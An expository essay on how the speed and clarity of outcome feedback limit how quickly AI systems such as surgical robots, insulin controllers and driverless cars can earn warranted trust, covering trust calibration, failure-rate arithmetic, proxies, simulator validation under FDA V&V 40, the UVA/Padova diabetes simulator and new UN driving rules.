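Waymo can count its crashes because they happen within seconds of the mistakes that cause them and are hard to miss. Other AI systems work in domains where consequences take months to appear, go unnoticed or have several possible causes, so a team can build a capable system and still have little evidence that it works.

### Trust and trustworthiness

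*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes trust, a user's willingness to accept vulnerability or delegate a task, from trustworthiness, a property of the system such as its competence or reliability. Users often trust a system too much or too little. If a robot drops one parcel in 100, a manager who believes it drops one in 1,000 may give it fragile goods, while a manager who believes it drops one in ten may pay people to do work the robot could do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls these errors overtrust and undertrust, and uses John Lee and Katrina See's term "calibrated trust" for confidence that matches what a system can do.

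People can trust a system the right amount by luck. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers consider trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A manager who trusts a reliable robot because of its friendly voice does not meet this condition, because the manager would trust an unreliable robot with the same voice just as much. Researchers usually measure trust by how often people follow a system's advice, which is little evidence of why they follow it.

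A system earns trust through evidence that would have looked different if the system were worse. The consequences of its outputs can provide such evidence, but far more in some domains than in others.

### Five dimensions of feedback

Feedback tightness is how quickly and reliably the people who judge a system learn the consequences of its outputs, and how confidently they can trace those consequences to the system. For a surgical robot that stitches two ends of an intestine together, the **delay** is the time until a bad result appears, which may be several days for a leak. **Visibility** is the chance that the people judging the robot learn of the result. If the patient falls ill at home and goes to another hospital, the surgical team may never hear about the leak. **Attribution** is how confidently they can trace the result to the robot, which is difficult for a leak because either bad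 stitches or a poor blood supply can cause one.

Delay, visibility and attribution determine how much a team can learn from one operation. The **number of judged cases**, meaning operations with a known outcome, determines how fast the evidence accumulates. A robot with 1,000 operations and 200 follow-ups has only 200. The **severity of each error** determines how low the failure rate has to be and how many failures the team can tolerate while measuring that rate.

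### Lessons from human expertise

Psychologists have studied the same problem in human experts. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, distinguishes kind learning environments, which give people accurate and timely feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. People in wicked environments can become confident in judgements that are quite wrong. Weather forecasting is one of his examples of a kind environment, because forecasters soon learn whether it rained. His example of a wicked one is the hospital emergency room, from a 2001 book quoted in Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*. Emergency room doctors rarely see how a treatment turned out, because patients go home or move to another ward.

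Fast and plentiful feedback can also mislead. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, which always came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. He saw every outcome but attributed it to the wrong cause.

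Hogarth and colleagues trace such errors to a mismatch between the situations in which people learn and those in which they apply what they learned. More cases average out a random mismatch, but if the mismatch is systematic, they may only increase people's confidence. For example, a manager who sees the performance only of the applicants they hired can't learn how the rejected ones would have done. Singh's learned simulators had the same problem with walking robots, because the recordings they learned from contained no falls.

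Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". By this standard, a fire commander's feeling that a building will collapse deserves more trust than a trader's feeling about a share price.

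They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks but not others, without knowing which are which. AI systems can have equally uneven abilities. Yee and colleagues' surgical system grasped and cut the appendix in three live rabbits, but it could not reliably identify the current phase of the operation.

Kahneman and Klein look at a person's environment to judge whether that person could have become skilled. This test is less suited to an AI system, which can acquire its skill somewhere else, such as in a simulator. Weak feedback where the system works therefore doesn't prove that it is incompetent, but the people judging it still need feedback to find out whether it is.

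An AI system may also deserve more trust than a human expert in a domain where both are often wrong. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared statistical formulas with human judgement, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans in 8, and 65 showed no difference. But building a good formula requires a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions, so somebody has to collect feedback on outcomes first.

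### Feedback as a limit on what AI can do

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (November 2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that AI improves fastest at tasks that developers can simulate accurately. Walking is easy to simulate because, in the words of robotics executive Brian Machado, "the floor doesn't do anything". Using a hammer is harder to simulate because the hammer moves in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction could teach the robot a grip that fails in reality. Lee applies the same argument to Go, programming and mathematics. A program that plays Go against itself follows the same rules as it would against a person, programming languages have exact rules, and a computer can check a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. Lee expects slower progress in most office work, because it involves other people,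 whom developers can hardly simulate.

Lee's hammer example is weaker than it seems. Lee illustrates it with a 2017 experiment in which a policy trained by trial and error held a simulated hammer awkwardly. The experiment shows that the training allowed an odd grip, but not that a good simulated grip fails on a real hand. Lee also writes that nobody can simulate objects such as rope accurately enough to train a robot. Zhang and colleagues' simulator ranked rope-threading policies well, but they had fitted it to recordings of the rope and used it for testing rather than training.

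In *What's Easy Now?* (May 2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a related argument about coding agents, AI systems that write software and run it to check their work. He predicts that agents will eventually find tasks with accurate feedback easy and tasks without it hard. By this reasoning, a database's storage engine could be easier for them to build than a website, even though the website may look easier. A storage engine has a precise specification, so an agent with the right tools can test and correct its work without waiting for anyone. Only people can judge whether a website is pleasant to use, and they are slow and inconsistent. Brooker adds that agents are still weak at concurrent programs, which do several things at once, because mistakes there can silently corrupt data. He offers all this as a hypothesis and gives no measurements.

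Li (2026) draws the boundaries differently in *Metis AI*, a preprint from May, putting physical tasks such as surgery in a category called "World-Movers" because they require a body, involve irreversible actions and face the reality gap. Li does not analyse these tasks further. The preprint mainly covers digital tasks that are still hard to automate, such as planning care for a cancer patient whose family disagrees about the goals of treatment.

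How quickly and clearly results appear does not depend on which of Li's categories a task belongs to. Picking items in a warehouse is physical, but its results are immediate and obvious, whereas the results of a cancer plan made on a screen may take years to appear. Li's example also exposes a gap in Lee's and Brooker's arguments, because better feedback would not settle whether the family should want a longer life or a more comfortable one. People have to agree on what counts as success before consequences can show whether a system achieved it.

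Lee and Brooker mainly explain how AI becomes capable. A policy can get years of simulated practice overnight, but evidence of its real-world consequences accumulates only as fast as they occur.

### How long a clean record takes

By the 3/n rule from the previous section, a team needs about $3/p$ cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$. If it can judge $v$ cases a day, collecting them takes $3/(pv)$ days. The outcome of the last case arrives $d$ days later, so the total wait in days is

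$$T \approx \frac{3}{p\,v} + d$$

A warehouse needs 3,000 picks without a failure to show that its robot fails in fewer than one pick in 1,000. At 10,000 picks a day, that takes about seven hours, and any mistakes are discovered within a day. To show that a robot causes serious complications in fewer than one operation in 300, a hospital needs 900 operations without one. At two operations a day, with a 30-day follow-up, that takes 480 days.

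| Situation | $p$ | $v$ | $d$ | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picks | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | under 1 | about 1 day |
| Operations at one hospital | 1 in 300 | 2 | 30 | 480 days |
| The same operations at 20 hospitals | 1 in 300 | 40 | 30 | 53 days |
| One hospital that notices half of all complications | 1 in 300 | 2 | 30 | 930 days |
| Robot injures a warehouse worker | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 | under 1 | 3,000 days |

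*Illustrative figures, calculated from the formula.*

Adding hospitals shortens the time needed to collect cases, but the wait can never fall below the 30 days of follow-up. Collection takes longer when complications go unnoticed. If the hospital notices only a share $s$ of complications, it has to replace $p$ with $sp$, which it can do only if it knows $s$.

Weak attribution has a much larger effect. Suppose 5% of patients have the same complication after an operation by a good human surgeon. Even a perfect robot would then probably not get through 900 operations with a clean record, so the hospital has to compare complication rates instead. If it knows the usual rate $b$ exactly and the robot's rate turns out to be the same, ruling out an increase of $\delta$ takes about

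$$n \approx b(1-b)\left(\frac{1.645}{\delta}\right)^2$$

operations, where 1.645 is the value for one-sided 95% confidence. With $b = 0.05$ and $\delta = 1/300$, that is about 11,600 operations, or 16 years at two a day.

When failures do more harm, people demand a lower failure rate $p$, which lengthens the wait. The test itself also does more harm. If the true failure rate is exactly $p$, then $3/p$ cases produce three failures on average, which would be three dropped items in the warehouse or three injured patients in the hospital.

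The formula is optimistic in other ways. A single complication would extend the hospital's 480-day wait to about two years. Updating the robot's software during the wait would weaken the earlier evidence, as updates do for Waymo's cars.

### Physical testing as a bottleneck in science

Because $v$ counts only judged cases, an AI system that produces more outputs doesn't earn trust any faster unless testing speeds up too. Scientific research already has this problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). About 41% said their backlog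 of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

A backlog grows when AI helps laboratories produce hypotheses faster than they can test them. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number of promising ones it produces from ten to 20, it will have 120 untested hypotheses after a year. Automating the tests would help, but the Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that so far the experiments laboratories can automate are mostly some of those in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

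Checking AI's work also takes time. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to see whether it does what a model predicted.

The survey shows that testing holds back many scientists, but not that it holds back science as a whole. Fewer than half of the respondents said their bottleneck had moved to later stages, which include work other than physical tests. The answers are also personal estimates from people recruited through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

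### Five domains compared

The table rates five uses of AI on the five dimensions.

| Domain | Delay | Visibility | Attribution | Judged cases | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone racing | Seconds | High | Mostly clear | Many flights a day | A broken drone |
| Driving | Seconds | High for crashes, low for near misses | Shared with other road users | Many, but few in rare situations | Up to several deaths |
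| Insulin dosing | Hours for blood sugar, years for organ damage | High with a glucose sensor | Mixed with food, exercise and illness | Many patient-days | Up to a death |
| Rehabilitation | Weeks to months | Moderate | Weak, because patients also recover naturally | Few patients per clinic | Falls, pain or a poorer recovery |
| Structural design | Years to decades | Low until an extreme load | Mixed with construction and maintenance | Few, and all different | Up to many deaths |

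*Illustrative judgements rather than measurements.*

Drone racing gives fast feedback on every aspect of performance, which helps explain why researchers could show so quickly that a policy beats human champions. Driving gives equally fast feedback on crashes, but the most serious errors are rare, so Waymo needed hundreds of millions of driverless miles just to approach the distance required to draw a conclusion about deaths.

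Insulin dosing shows why the ratings apply to a particular claim rather than to a whole domain. A glucose sensor can reveal within hours that a dose was too large. It takes years to establish whether the same dosing policy protects a patient's eyes and kidneys, so a system can earn trust for the first claim long before the second. A pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, but each depends on the ones before it, so they don't count as 288 independent tests. It is better to count nights without dangerously low blood sugar. With 1,000 patients, it would take about 30 days to show that fewer than one night in 10,000 goes wrong.

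In rehabilitation, working out what caused a result is a bigger problem than waiting for it. Many patients improve after a stroke whether or not they use a robot, and those who use one usually also see a therapist, so watching more patients improve would not show how much the robot helped. Randomly assigning patients to the robot or to ordinary therapy could show this, but a single clinic may not have enough patients for both groups.

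People trust new buildings enough to walk into them, even though structural design has the loosest feedback in the table. They would have no good reason to do so if trust depended only on waiting to see how finished designs perform.

### When fast feedback misleads

Tight feedback on the wrong outcome can build trust that the system doesn't deserve. *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard textbook on using AI to design computer chips, describes a design that looks reasonable in a quick estimate and promising in simulation but fails when engineers check the timing of its circuits. The quick estimate is a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal because it is easier to obtain. A system that optimizes the proxy can keep improving its score while the real result stays the same or gets worse.

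Physical tasks have proxies too. An exoskeleton that pushes harder may help a patient walk faster today, and that feedback is quick and visible. But if the patient's own muscles do less work, the patient may recover less strength over the following months. In Peng and colleagues' ManiGuard tests, simulated success rates closely matched real ones but barely predicted how often the robot would break safety rules.

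Rare harms can stay hidden even when feedback is fast and measures the right thing. In the earlier warehouse example, checking the robot's picks took about a day, but showing that the robot injures a worker less than once in 10 million picks would take more than eight years. After a month of good results, the staff may feel they know the robot well, although they have learned almost nothing about injuries.

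Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, argues that people who run complex systems can't learn about a risk that is missing from their experience, so even operators who apply their experience perfectly will make mistakes. Brooker cites the Chernobyl reactor, whose deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, asked how the operators could have compensated for design errors they didn't know about. The premortem, which Kahneman and Klein recommend, is a quick way to look for such risks. Team members imagine that their project has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. Their answers suggest failures to test for but can't show how likely those failures are.

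Human supervisors also hide errors when they correct them. Suppose a surgical robot makes a dangerous mistake in one operation in 100, and the supervising surgeon corrects 95% of these mistakes in time. Patients then come to harm in one operation in 2,000. If the hospital takes this as the robot's own rate and removes the supervisor, harm becomes 20 times as frequent. Hogarth and colleagues describe the same error in hiring, where a selection test seems to work because the people it selects also get excellent mentors.

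A robot's safety record can get worse even if the robot doesn't change. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. If the surgeon corrected only 80% of the robot's dangerous mistakes instead of 95%, the rate of harm would rise to one operation in 500.

Counting every intervention as a failure avoids missing the failures that supervisors prevented, but it introduces a smaller error because supervisors sometimes step in when the system would have managed alone. Engineers can replay interventions in simulation to estimate what would have happened without them, but the estimate is only as reliable as the simulator.

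### How slow domains can earn trust

Loose feedback can sometimes be tightened. Commoncog points out that Hogarth's distinction applies to the conditions under which people learn, which they can often improve. A hospital could send emergency doctors the later records of their patients. The maker of a surgical robot could pay for follow-up visits to learn how patients fared, and could write down its predictions in advance so that nobody can reinterpret them afterwards. These measures make outcomes more visible and easier to attribute, but they don't shorten the delay before outcomes appear.

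Structural engineers avoid much of the delay by testing parts. A bridge may stand for decades before its worst storm, but a laboratory can test a steel beam to breaking point in an afternoon. Engineers combine the results of many such tests with well-tested equations, add a safety margin and have another engineer check the design. Kahneman and Klein mention structural engineers as experts who tend to know the limits of their knowledge, and they attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

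AI-generated designs can go through the same tests and calculations as human designs, so people don't have to trust the system that produced them. These checks fail when the parts interact in a way nobody has modelled. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 40 miles an hour in 1940, four months after it opened. Its designers had not considered how wind could make the deck twist.

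A validated simulator can also replace some of the waiting for real outcomes. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched many simulated outcomes of a random process, one after another, and then judged its probabilities quite accurately. For insulin dosing, the US drug regulator accepts a simulator of diabetes patients in place of animal trials. But evidence from a simulator supports trust only in the outcomes that someone has checked against reality, and long delays and rare harms make that check difficult too. For example, matching blood sugar measurements over a day is not evidence that a simulator can predict kidney damage over ten years.

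Using a system in stages lets it build a track record while its mistakes still do little harm. *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* proposes that teams should require more evidence the harder a decision is to undo and the further its damage could spread. Each stage also needs a check that is independent of the system and can reject its results. In chip design, an AI system may propose ideas freely, but its work needs much stronger evidence before anyone uses it in the final manufacturing patterns, which are very expensive to change.

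A surgical robot could similarly start by moving the camera, then hold tissue aside, and cut only after building a good record at both. This limits the harm from early errors, but holding tissue gives little evidence about cutting, so cutting still has to be assessed on its own cases. The record must also include the supervisor's corrections, or the early stages will overstate the robot's ability.

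Reversible steps are valuable because they leave time for feedback, a point on which Li draws on economic research. Suppose an irreversible action has a 70% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 30% chance of harm worth 20. Its expected value is $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$, which seems to favour acting now. If the team can first run a test that shows which outcome would follow but lowers the total payoff by 1, the expected value of waiting is $0.7 \times 10 - 1 = 6$, because the team acts only when the result is good.

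Li argues that AI systems built to maximize expected value neglect this benefit because they treat each decision as a single calculation. That is true of some systems, but a policy that plans over many steps can learn to wait if its training includes both the test and the irreversible harm. Waiting also has to be safe. A surgeon can wait for biopsy results before removing a suspicious growth, but can't delay stopping a haemorrhage.

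## When regulators accept simulated evidence

Regulators often have to decide whether to allow a medical device or a driverless car before it has any record of real-world use. Simulated tests can supply some of the missing evidence if there are good reasons to trust the simulator. Engineers use three kinds of check to judge whether there are.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks whether the equations match reality closely enough for a particular use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much error uncertain inputs could cause in the result.

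An engineer can verify a simulation of the block sliding across a table without using a real block. If the block starts at 1 m/s and the friction coefficient is 0.3, the exact solution is a slide of 17.0 cm. A simulator with a time step of 1/60 s gives 16.2 cm, and halving the step gives 16.6 cm. Because the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, the engineer can extrapolate from these two results to about 17.0 cm without knowing the exact solution.

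Validation requires a test with a real block. If the block stops after 10.2 cm and the simulator predicted a different distance, the simulator is wrong about this table, however precisely it solves its equations. If the engineer knows only that the friction coefficient is between 0.3 and 0.5, uncertainty quantification replaces the single prediction with a range from 10.2 to 17.0 cm.

Verification should come first because fitting can hide a numerical error. An engineer who uses the coarse time step and fits friction to a real slide of 17.0 cm gets a coefficient of about 0.286 instead of 0.3. The simulator then matches that slide but overshoots by 0.8 cm with a finer time step. The slide can't serve as validation either, because it supplied the friction value. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) defines validation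 as a test against data that the engineers did not use to build the model.

### How much checking is enough?

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for medical device simulations that ties the amount of checking to the harm a wrong answer could do. ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* lists 13 credibility factors, such as the accuracy of the numerical solution, that a team matches to the level of risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on the standard in its November 2023 guidance, partly because V&V 40 assumes that engineers will compare models with laboratory tests, while they can check some models only against data from animals or patients.

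The FDA's procedure has nine steps. A team first states a question about the real world, which should be narrower than "Is the device safe?" It then describes the context of use, meaning what the simulator will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. Third, it rates the model risk, which combines the simulator's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision.

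In the next three steps, the team plans its evidence, sets a goal for each credibility factor and explains why the plan would be enough. The FDA recommends that the team discuss the plan with the agency at this point. The team then collects the evidence, judges whether it is good enough and writes a report.

Suppose a team wants to use a simulator like Oh and colleagues' to screen policies for removing an appendix before testing one on a live animal.

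| Step | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Question | Would this policy push an instrument against its port hard enough to injure the animal? |
| Context of use | The simulator rejects policies that push too hard. The team tests the rest on a cadaver, and a surgeon supervises the first live operations. |
| Model risk | Medium. A wrong answer could injure an animal, but the cadaver test limits the simulator's influence. |
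| Credibility goals | Smaller time steps and tissue blocks don't change which policies fail. Simulated and real port forces agree for several policies and several animals. |
| Evidence | Tests of the code, estimates of numerical error and comparisons with cadavers |

*An illustration of the procedure rather than a case the FDA has reviewed.*

If the team skipped the cadaver test, the possible injury would be the same, but the simulator would have more influence on the decision. This would raise the model risk, so the team would need stronger evidence.

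Pathmanathan gives an example of grading one credibility factor, the number of test samples. The lowest grade is for a single sample, the next is for several samples but too few for statistics, and the highest is for a statistically relevant number. Oh and colleagues checked their simulator against only one animal's appendix. The position error they found would be serious for judging whether the policy can grasp the appendix, but it may matter less for judging the force on a port, which depends largely on how the arm moves. The team would also need to try some rejected policies on a cadaver, which Yee and colleagues did not do.

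The procedure sets no passing score. In the FDA's webinar on the guidance (2024), Brent Craven, an FDA science adviser, said that even V&V 40 gives no way to calculate a final credibility score and that the justification is sometimes somewhat subjective. Although two reviewers would be answering the same question, they could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

An audience member asked whether simulation alone could support approval of a device in the highest risk class. Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team at the FDA, replied that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", because both the influence and the consequences would be near their maximum. Donaldson thought a statistical blend of real and simulated clinical trials would be easier.

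### Virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

The best-known success predates both documents and involves the artificial pancreas, a device for people with type 1 diabetes. Their bodies produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures their glucose, and a controller calculates how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too much insulin can lower glucose to a dangerous level within hours.

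Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator, known as UVA/Padova, to test such controllers. It treats the body as a set of connected compartments. Two of them hold glucose:

$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = P + R_a - U_b - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t,\qquad \frac{dG_t}{dt} = k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t - U_i$$

Here $G_p$ is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and $G_t$ is the glucose in slower tissues. The body produces glucose at rate $P$ and absorbs it from meals at rate $R_a$. The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate $U_b$, and the kidneys excrete it at rate $E$ when blood glucose is too high. Insulin reduces $P$ and increases $U_i$, the rate at which the slower tissues use glucose. Further equations describe the stomach, the gut and the passage of insulin from the skin to the blood.

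A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's 26 free parameters. The first version had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that the researchers had reliable distributions of these parameters only for adults without diabetes. They kept the variation between people and changed some averages to represent diabetes, for example by raising glucose production. They derived the adolescents and children from the diabetic adults in the same way, so the virtual children rested partly on assumptions about how children differ from adults.

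The simulator also reproduced the faults of real glucose sensors. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) warns that independent Gaussian noise represents these sensors poorly. The simulated sensors had a delay, calibration errors, and noise in which each error depended on earlier ones. The distribution of simulated errors was close to that of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients.

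Simulation also allowed tests that would be unethical in people. In one, a faulty pump emptied its reservoir of 300 units of insulin at full speed. In a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, glucose took 37.5 minutes to fall from 110 to 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose. In an insensitive patient, the same fall took more than two hours. These times indicate how quickly an alarm would have to work.

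In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. In April, the agency allowed a human trial of a controller whose only preclinical evidence came from simulation. Kovatchev and colleagues described the acceptance as limited to certain preclinical experiments and wrote that simulation remained "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

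### Low glucose in real patients

Human trials soon showed that low glucose was much more frequent in patients than in the simulator, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) compared the original simulator and its 2013 update with data from 24 adults who ate dinner and breakfast on two occasions.

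| Measure | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| High-glucose events | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Low-glucose events | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

*Results for 96 periods after meals, from Visentin. Low means below 70 mg/dL and high means above 180.*

The 2008 version of the simulator matched average glucose almost perfectly but produced only about half as many low-glucose events as real patients had. The 2013 version came close to the real number of these events but overstated how much time patients spent with low glucose.

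The comparison favored both versions of the simulator. For each real glucose curve, Visentin gave 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin, then used the one whose curve matched best. The best match for the same person often differed between dinner and breakfast. The results therefore support the claim that the virtual adults cover the range of real responses, but they don't show that the simulator can predict how a particular person will respond.

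At least part of the original error came from two missing mechanisms. When glucose falls below a person's normal level, insulin becomes more effective at making tissues take up glucose, and the hormone glucagon prompts the liver to release more of it. Dalla Man and colleagues added both effects in 2013. They also lowered the virtual patients' average baseline glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL, the typical target in recent trials, so the patients started closer to the low range. They added rules to exclude randomly generated patients with implausible physiology.

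The 2008 and 2013 versions also wrongly gave the same meal the same effect at breakfast as at dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out. The FDA had accepted both versions only for single meals. *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) added changes in insulin sensitivity during the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have towards morning. The evidence for the daily changes was thin, because Visentin's earlier work had sorted only 20 patients into seven daily patterns and the average difference between meals was not statistically significant.

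The simulator also doesn't model the effect of exercise on glucose, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, which therefore used a different simulator to test a controller during physical activity.

### Why the simulator could replace animals

The FDA's decision on the 2008 simulator depended on how simulation compared with animal trials, which were small and had their own gap from human patients, so an error in the number of low-glucose events was not enough reason to reject it. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that 300 virtual patients would represent the differences between people better than a few animals could. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating one patient's day took under two seconds, so simulating a day for all 300 would take less than ten minutes.

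Frequent glucose readings also made the simulator easy to check, because researchers could compare whole curves within hours of a meal.

The simulator was used only to help decide whether a controller was ready for a supervised human trial, where staff could respond to low glucose. In the FDA's later terms, its influence on that decision was high, but supervision reduced the consequences of an error. The same evidence would have been far too weak to justify sending patients home with an untested controller. The human trials also produced the data that exposed the simulator's error and helped correct it.

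### Virtual tests of driverless cars

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They are a technical regulation and UN Regulation 185, which governs vehicle approval. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-road trials that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists requirements for a safety case (a documented argument with its supporting evidence) and for monitoring after the vehicles are on the road.

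Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the usual procedure for UN vehicle regulations, which gives countries six months to object. Regulation 185 was therefore probably not yet in force in early December 2026.

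The European Union has had its own regulation on fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first only for small production series. It covers the whole virtual toolchain, meaning the linked programs that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic. A manufacturer must state the toolchain's assumptions and limits, verify the software, compare its results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. V&V 40 includes largely the same checks.

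The UN system is still developing, and a draft guidance document explains how to apply the rules, including those on simulation. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard that gives developers and regulators a common way to show that virtual tests are trustworthy (Highways News, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*). The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the UN rules but called them a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

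A self-driving car needs validation for many more situations than an insulin controller. A simulator may reproduce braking on a dry test track to within a few centimetres and still misrepresent how cones look to a camera at night. Its accuracy on the track would then be weak evidence of its accuracy in freeway construction zones, where Waymo's cars had trouble. Regulators therefore have good reason to require road trials and monitoring as well.

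### Learned policies and learned simulators

A team that tests a learned policy in a physics simulator can follow the FDA's procedure, assessing the simulator under the 2023 guidance and the policy under separate guidance for device software. The 2023 guidance covers only models built on physical or biological principles, so it excludes learned simulators such as Zbinden and colleagues' surgical video model.

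Verification establishes much less when the simulator is a learned neural network. Engineers can check that the software runs the network correctly, but there are no governing equations whose exact solution the network should approach. They can't use smaller time steps to detect that it has learned to turn missed grasps into successful ones, so nearly all the evidence has to come from validation.

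Many simulators combine physics with learned parts. In the webinar, Pathmanathan advised separating the two as far as possible and assessing each with the appropriate guidance. This works reasonably well for an actuator network, whose predicted torques engineers can compare with measurements, but badly for a residual model like the one used to train the racing drone Swift. That model exists only to correct its particular simulator's errors, so engineers have to validate the two together.

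AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, raised a related objection to the draft guidance. It wanted the FDA to judge models by their context of use rather than their type, and asked for guidance on submissions that combine several models (RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals). Its members would benefit from looser limits, but the argument has some merit. The diabetes simulator missed half the low-glucose events even though its equations described the body's processes. An extensively validated learned model could be more accurate under the conditions it was tested in, though physical equations usually give better grounds for predictions outside those conditions.

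In January 2025, the FDA proposed a framework for AI models used in drug development. It also starts from the context of use and the model's risk, but it doesn't cover devices such as surgical robots. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the draft raises the problem of data drift, in which a model's inputs change over time or between places of use. A team would therefore have to keep checking a model after its first approval. For automated vehicles, the agenda for follow-up work on the UN rules still includes discussion of end-to-end systems, in which one learned system handles everything from sensing to driving.

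Optimizing a policy in a simulator creates a problem that ordinary validation can miss. Suppose a team had used the 2008 diabetes simulator to train an insulin policy by reinforcement learning. The simulator produced low glucose too rarely, so the policy would have been penalized too little for large doses and might have learned to give more insulin than is safe. Testing it in the same simulator would have hidden the error. Validation with cautious, hand-designed controllers might also have missed it, because they would seldom have given such large doses.

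Researchers now test learned insulin controllers on copies of this simulator. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used 20 virtual patients from an open-source version and described the original as FDA-approved. The FDA's 2008 acceptance was narrower than that, and it doesn't automatically extend to a copy or to a policy tested on the same virtual patients it trained on. A team could make the test more independent by training in one simulator and testing in another with different equations. The team should also compare simulated and real glucose under the doses the trained policy chooses, starting with small doses in a supervised trial.
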